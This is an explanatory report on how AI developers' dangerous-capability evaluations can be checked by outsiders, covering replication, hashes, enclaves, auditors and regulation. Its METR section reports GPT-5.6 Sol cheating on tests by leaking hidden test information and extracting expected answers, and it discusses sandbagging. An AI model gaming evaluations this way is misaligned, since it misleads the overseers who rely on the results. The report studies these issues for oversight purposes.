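Tests of AI research ability often use the company's own work. OpenAI's debugging test contains 41 real bugs from its research that each took experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them, below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. KernelGen 1P tests whether a model can write fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, so an outsider would need the hardware as well as the questions.

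Anthropic tests its models on engineering problems that its staff have solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score 85%. The company also reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. To check that claim, an outsider would need Anthropic's internal records and an estimate of how fast it would have progressed without AI.

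For Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy were no longer informative, and its conclusion relied on a survey of employees. Anthropic's newer engineering test has a score and a stated threshold, which makes the evidence easier to state but not easier to check, because Anthropic chose both the problems and the threshold.

One proposed solution is to place evaluators inside the company, which would suit evidence that can't be shared outside it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "embedded" outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could read staff survey answers, check whether the engineering problems are typical of the company's work, and see how much of that work the model does.

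The main risk of outside evaluation is that readers learn little from it. Anthropic summarizes METR's work on Opus 5.5 in one sentence, describing the findings as consistent with its own assessment. That doesn't tell readers what METR measured or how close the result was. Embedded evaluators will have the same problem unless they can publish their findings, including disagreements, without the company's approval. They may also become less critical as they get to know the staff.

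### Was it the same model?

Outside evaluators usually test a model before launch, while the developer is still changing it. SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints of Astra, so its scores may not exactly match the released version's. OpenAI also warns that the scores it reports for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

The simplest solution is to give evaluators the final version, but this delays the release. A compromise would be to run the full set of tests on an earlier checkpoint and repeat a sample on the final one.

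Developers could also prove which version an evaluator tested. A hash is a short code computed from a file, in this case the one that holds a model's weights, and changing a single number in the file changes the hash. If the evaluator and the developer published the same hash, readers would know that the tested and released files were identical. If the hashes differed, readers couldn't tell whether the change was trivial or major. Customers of an online service also never see the file it runs on, so they would need separate proof that the company is using the tested one.

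### Reporting standards, logs and sealed tests

When outsiders can't run a test, developers can still report it well enough for others to judge it. STREAM, published in 2025, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in system cards. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test relates to, how they wrote and marked it, how they got the best performance from the model, what the model and human experts scored, and how the results led to the conclusion.

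OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA gives the number of questions (108), their source, the number of scientists who provided a comparison (19), the 54% threshold, and Astra's score with and without refusals (41.4% and 45.4%). Both scores are below the threshold, so readers can see that the test counts against the High conclusion, which rests on the other three tests.

STREAM covers what developers report but not the records of each run, which Reuel and colleagues treat as outside its scope. It also depends on developers filling it in, and the same researchers note that people have not widely adopted this kind of documentation in the past. In their collection of public results, 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

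Published logs give outsiders much more information than scores alone. OpenAI found a fault in one of its retired biology tests by reading transcripts. The model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target without being told how many there were, but some earlier checkpoints worked out from a setting whose name included "single_true" that there was only one. A reader who had only the score could not have noticed this.

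Developers can't publish full logs of dangerous tests, but they could show them to vetted readers or publish them with the dangerous parts removed. OpenAI had to correct Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public medical benchmark, almost three weeks after release because of a misconfiguration. Outsiders can catch such an error by rerunning HealthBench, but they depend on OpenAI to find one in a test like Sandbox Bench, which they can't rerun.

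A more ambitious idea is to let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it. One way to do this uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The process has four steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test.
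2. The hardware produces a signed statement showing that the enclave contains that program and nothing else.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Each releases its key only after checking the statement.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

If the evaluation ran in a secure enclave, the developer would not see the questions, the evaluator could not copy the model, and the enclave's statement could include the model's hash. But evaluators also need to read transcripts to catch agents that cheat, as CAISI found when it reviewed its own tests, so the two sides would have to agree to release them to the evaluator. An enclave also can't supply the human trials, the company's internal records or a well-chosen threshold.

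### Should auditors run every benchmark?

Under the proposal for outside auditors described earlier, a company would submit its model at least a week before release. The auditors would ideally be nonprofits funded by companies, governments and donors, so that they didn't depend on any single funder, and companies would have no seats on their boards.

For threshold evaluations, the most useful part of the proposal is that companies could give their private tests to the auditor, which would run them on every company's models and publish only the results. The auditor could then run Anthropic's engineering test on OpenAI's model, and OpenAI's tests on Anthropic's models. A developer would find it much harder to influence its score on a rival's test.

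Supporters of independent replication compare it with Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. The tests are voluntary, and manufacturers take part because good ratings help them sell cars. Manufacturers attacked the programme at first and claimed that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later.

Independent crash testing is a good comparison for rerunning public benchmarks but a weaker one for threshold evaluations. A crash tester needs only a car that anyone can buy, while an AI evaluator may need secret test questions and a version of the model that is not for sale. A good safety rating also helps sell a car, whereas evidence that a model could help make weapons brings restrictions.

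Financial auditing is a closer match, since auditors examine a company's confidential records and publish an opinion on them. The United States adopted common accounting standards after the Great Depression and created a public board to oversee auditors in 2002, after further corporate scandals. This history suggests that AI auditors would also need shared rules and an overseer.

There are three main objections:

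- **Cost.** Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a system card covers dozens of tests. Some of the threshold tests are much cheaper. PostTrainBench Lite takes at most 60 hours on one graphics processor for a full pass, not counting the cost of using the model.
- **Timing.** A week may be enough for automated benchmarks, but not for a trial with people. Developers can also reach conclusions very quickly. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra the day after reaching that conclusion, based on evaluations from the previous few days. No outsider could have repeated them in time. The delay matters less when a developer announces a danger than when it rules one out.
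- **Dependence.** Under the proposal, the company would still tell the auditor which tests to run. As CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro showed, the choice of tests can change the verdict on a model. An auditor that relies on the company for access also has a reason not to annoy it.

Large customers could help with the last problem by refusing to buy models that no third party has tested. The US government has taken a step in this direction. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, to support evaluation of AI when agencies buy it.

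### What the rules require

The European Union has the strongest powers to test models. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a company's documents are not enough to determine whether it has complied with the law, or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can demand access through the programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It could therefore test a model without the developer's agreement, but it would still need good tests and staff who can run them.

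Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. It commits them to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

American rules require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how far third-party evaluators were involved in their risk assessments but does not require them to involve any. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 focus on audits. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. An auditor can check that a company followed its safety policy without repeating any tests, so audit rules help with replication only if they also give auditors access to the test questions and a version of the model without its safeguards.

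In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an auditor would need a company's permission to rerun its undisclosed tests.

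## What do gaps on public benchmarks say about the undisclosed evaluations?

When others can reproduce a developer's public benchmark scores, the developer has shown that it can run a test properly, which is some reason to believe the results that nobody else can check. But a developer gains from a high score on a public benchmark, while a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can bring extra safeguards, delays and limits on who may use the model. The main worry with those tests is therefore a score that is too low.

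If outside testers get a lower score than the developer on a public benchmark, the developer may be better at eliciting the model's abilities, which is mildly reassuring about its tests for dangerous capabilities. A higher outside score may mean that the developer missed some of the model's ability, and it may have missed more on tests that no outsider has checked.

### Does a good record carry over?

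Developers run public and undisclosed tests on the same models, probably with much of the same software and many of the same staff. A team that tests the wrong checkpoint or mishandles crashes on GPQA Diamond would probably make the same mistake on an undisclosed virology test. If outside runs match the developer's scores on public benchmarks, such faults are less likely on the undisclosed tests too.

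Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer's scores match an outsider's 95% of the time and a careless developer's match 60% of the time. Each match then multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Three matches multiply the odds by about four, so a reader who initially thought the developer had a 50% chance of being careful would raise that to about 80%.

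The calculation does not work for judging a developer's honesty. A developer that would distort only the results nobody can check would still report its public benchmark scores accurately, because it expects others to rerun them. Replications would match its scores 95% of the time, the same rate as for an honest developer, so no number of matches changes the odds that a developer is honest.

Checking some of the evidence behind threshold conclusions also takes different skills from running a benchmark. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A negative answer presumably meant that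 the model could not do the work, so the miscount would have made Opus 4.6 look less dangerous.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case that the risk was very low relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey, internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR agreed with the conclusion, but partly because of its own evaluations of the model, and it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic's published GPQA score for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1, was within two points of Epoch AI's, but this did not reveal that the survey had been miscounted.

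### A score can be accurate and too low

A developer can understate a model's dangerous capabilities without lying. Before a launch, a company has an incentive to try several settings on a public benchmark and publish the best result, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. On a test of hacking skill, the staff could run the model once in a plain scaffold and record the score accurately, without trying other settings.

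Several practices that raise a model's score on a public benchmark are cautious on a danger test. Picking the best of six effort settings makes the model look as capable as it can be. Contamination also raises the score, which makes a developer more likely to declare a danger that isn't there. A safety reviewer should worry more about practices that lower the score, such as allowing one attempt, setting a tight token limit or marking crashes as failures.

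Readers can also learn more from an outsider's higher score than from a lower one. Outsiders can score low for reasons such as a poor scaffold or a faulty hosting company. If they score higher than the developer, and chance, cheating and different conditions don't explain it, they have found ability that the developer missed. The developer missed it despite wanting a high score, and it has less reason to look for ability on tests where it wants a low one.

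The table sorts some of the gaps from earlier sections by this rule.

| Test and model | Who scored higher | What the gap suggests about danger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.4 models on SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, by 7 to 16 points over a plain scaffold | Reassuring, because most of the gap closed when CAIS used OpenAI's own product |
| Five models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Developers, by 1 to 9 points | Mildly reassuring, though different machines may explain part of it |
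| o3-mini on FrontierMath | OpenAI, by over 20 points | Mildly reassuring, because OpenAI probably let the model reason for longer |
| o3 on FrontierMath | OpenAI, by about 15 points | Little, because the released model was different |
| GPT-6 Astra on virology questions | OpenAI, by about 2 points under the same marking rule | Little, because chance could explain it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro | CAIS, by about 3 points | Slightly worrying, because CAIS used a plain scaffold |
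| GPT-5 on MATH-500 | Artificial Analysis, probably, by 14 points | Worrying if the pair is sound, but the two scores may come from different configurations |

In most of these gaps the developer's score is higher, as expected if developers' scores average about five points more. That is reassuring only if better elicitation produced the difference. Dropping difficult tasks or publishing the luckiest run would also raise a score, but neither shows skill at bringing out a model's abilities.

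The GPT-5.4 case is the clearest because CAIS ran the models in both scaffolds. It also found that Codex's advantage over the plain scaffold was much larger for GPT-5, at 25%. A developer or outside evaluator who tested GPT-5 for dangerous coding abilities in the plain scaffold could therefore have greatly underestimated them.

### Do developers try as hard on danger tests?

The gaps in the table show that developers can elicit strong performance, but they might not try as hard on tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has made some effort, running GPT-5's threshold tests at a higher verbosity than customers could select and letting Astra use up to 64 helper agents in its hacking assessments.

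A developer's danger tests should be compared with the tests it runs for its launch. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it reported 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 91.9% in an "ultra mode" that hands parts of the work to other agents, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. A developer that offered such a mode to users but left it out of its danger tests would understate what those users could do.

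Outsiders can ask developers directly whether measured capabilities are misleading. Before GPT-5's release, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the capabilities it had measured were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A better scaffold would not fix deliberate underperformance. The checklist still depends on the company's word, though a false answer to a specific question would be more serious than a test that ended early.

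A second reply to the worry about low scores is that developers sometimes treat a threshold as reached without proof. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. If OpenAI applies the High safeguards anyway, a test score that is a few points too low does little harm.

Precautionary safeguards help only in the areas where a developer applies them. OpenAI also concluded that none of the three models reached High in AI self-improvement. Under-elicitation could do harm there, because a score that is too low would support leaving out safeguards. The same applies to OpenAI's conclusion that Astra falls short of Critical in biology. Outside evaluators with limited time should start with the capability levels a developer has ruled out.

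Companies can also gain from appearing to have dangerous technology. A model that is good at finding software flaws is attractive to security firms, and investors may like to hear that a company's AI speeds up its own research. These motives are probably weaker than the wish to avoid restrictions, but they keep the incentives from reversing completely.

### How close is the score to the threshold?

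The following example is hypothetical. A developer's policy is to rule out a dangerous ability if the model solves fewer than 50% of 100 tasks, and the developer reports 41%. The standard error is

√(0.41 × 0.59 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The upper end of the usual 95% interval is 41 + 1.96 × 4.9, or about 50.6%, so chance alone leaves the conclusion slightly in doubt. The interval should allow for luck in the choice of tasks, because a threshold concerns ability outside the test. A developer that calculated a one-sided 95% limit, with 1.645 in place of 1.96, would get 49.1% and could say it had ruled out the danger.

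The choice of scaffold matters more. Epoch AI found that it moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If those are percentage points and the developer's scaffold was weaker by a similar margin, the model would score 52% or 56% with the better one, which would reverse the conclusion even before allowing for chance.

The table repeats the calculation for a reported score of 15%, with the upper end of each 95% interval in brackets.

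| Reported score | 11 points added | 15 points added | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% (50.6%) | 52% (62%) | 56% (66%) | No |
| 15% (22%) | 26% (35%) | 30% (39%) | Yes |

At a score of 15%, the conclusion holds under both scaffold effects. Only a gap of about the size that Bjarnason and colleagues found for Devstral-2, almost 29 points, would put it in doubt. A gap that large would raise the score to 44%, with an upper limit of about 54%.

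With 100 tasks, the upper confidence limit stays under 50% only if the score plus any allowance for elicitation is about 40% or lower. A developer that allows 15 points for a better scaffold therefore needs a reported score of 25% or less. With 400 tasks, the upper limit for a score of 41% falls to 45.8%, but a better scaffold could still raise the score to 52%.

The margin also determines which replications are worth running. If the developer reports 15%, an outsider would have to more than triple the score to change the conclusion, so a second run has little value. If it reports 41%, a second run could matter a great deal, but only if the evaluator uses a different and preferably stronger scaffold. Scoring 41% again in the same scaffold would confirm the arithmetic but not resolve the main doubt. A score of 30% in a plain scaffold would add almost nothing, because the developer has already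 shown that the model can do better.

Some published threshold results can be compared with these gaps. Astra scored 45.4% on ProtocolQA with refusals counted as successes, and the 95% interval reaches 54.8%, just over the 54% threshold. This result did not affect Astra's classification, since OpenAI treated it as High in biology anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 fell 29 points short of the threshold on Anthropic's engineering problems, so a 15-point scaffold effect would still leave it well below.

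### When outsiders judged the danger higher

Anthropic's other measure of AI research ability was much closer to its threshold, and outsiders' estimate was higher than the company's. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace at which the company's models improve. The Opus 5.5 system card reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Haiku 5.5 card reported 1.7 times.

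METR studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its higher figure to including newer models that Anthropic had not released. The gap therefore does not show poor elicitation. But a threshold about the company's pace of progress should include its newest models, and leaving them out gave a lower number.

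The 1.9 figure also has weaknesses. METR used Anthropic's benchmark index, whose tasks are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. And METR attributes only about 80% of the extra speed to AI. Since 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, so the answer also depends on whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only AI's share.

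In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public benchmarks could not have discovered this disagreement about the threshold.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, Anthropic judged that this model fell short of the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. No benchmark score settled whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging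 Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of a scoring rule

How an evaluator scores a dangerous-capability test can matter as much as the scaffold. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to measure its time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version it called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex.

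Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
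| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and the same attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

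None of these rules for scoring cheating is clearly right for a test of dangerous capabilities. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat. Counting it as success credits Sol with programming ability it didn't show, although exploiting a flaw in the test environment is a skill that matters for cybersecurity. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative.

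METR's standard rule gives the lowest of the three numbers. That suits a comparison of how well models do honest work, but it is the least cautious choice for ruling out a danger. OpenAI's biology tests take the opposite approach and count refusals as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It added that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so an outside evaluator using different instructions might have got a different spread of figures.

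METR still concluded that Sol did not reach Critical in AI self-improvement. Its own test could not settle the question, so METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable if the scores were accurate and Sol was far below Critical, but it was not an independent check. METR's conclusion also covers only Critical, while OpenAI made the stronger claim that Sol falls short of High, the level below.

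The upper limit of models' abilities is becoming harder to measure. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR put the time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, a factor of about five. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests gave little evidence of its upper limit, which conclusions about thresholds depend on. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

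Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the larger error is in the other direction, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work. If he is right, a danger test made of tidy tasks could overstate the danger even when the developer has under-elicited the model. His argument applies better to research, where the work is messy, than to hacking, where a program either breaks into its target or doesn't.

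### Who trusts the developers?

The people closest to these evaluations disagree about how much outsiders should rely on them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

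Ajeya Cotra of METR is less inclined to accept the company's reading. In a comment thezvi quotes, she says the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy seems to have been crossed already, judging by her colleagues' report and the policy's text. thezvi credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation but would have liked fewer redactions, and he wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

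METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes donations and no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

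Dario Amodei has proposed rules that would reduce the need to trust AI developers, including his own company. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he wants government agencies or licensed outside organisations to run mandatory tests, and regulators to have the power to block a model's release or its use inside the company. He also proposes embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. They could check how hard staff had tried to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, which rerunning a public benchmark would not show.
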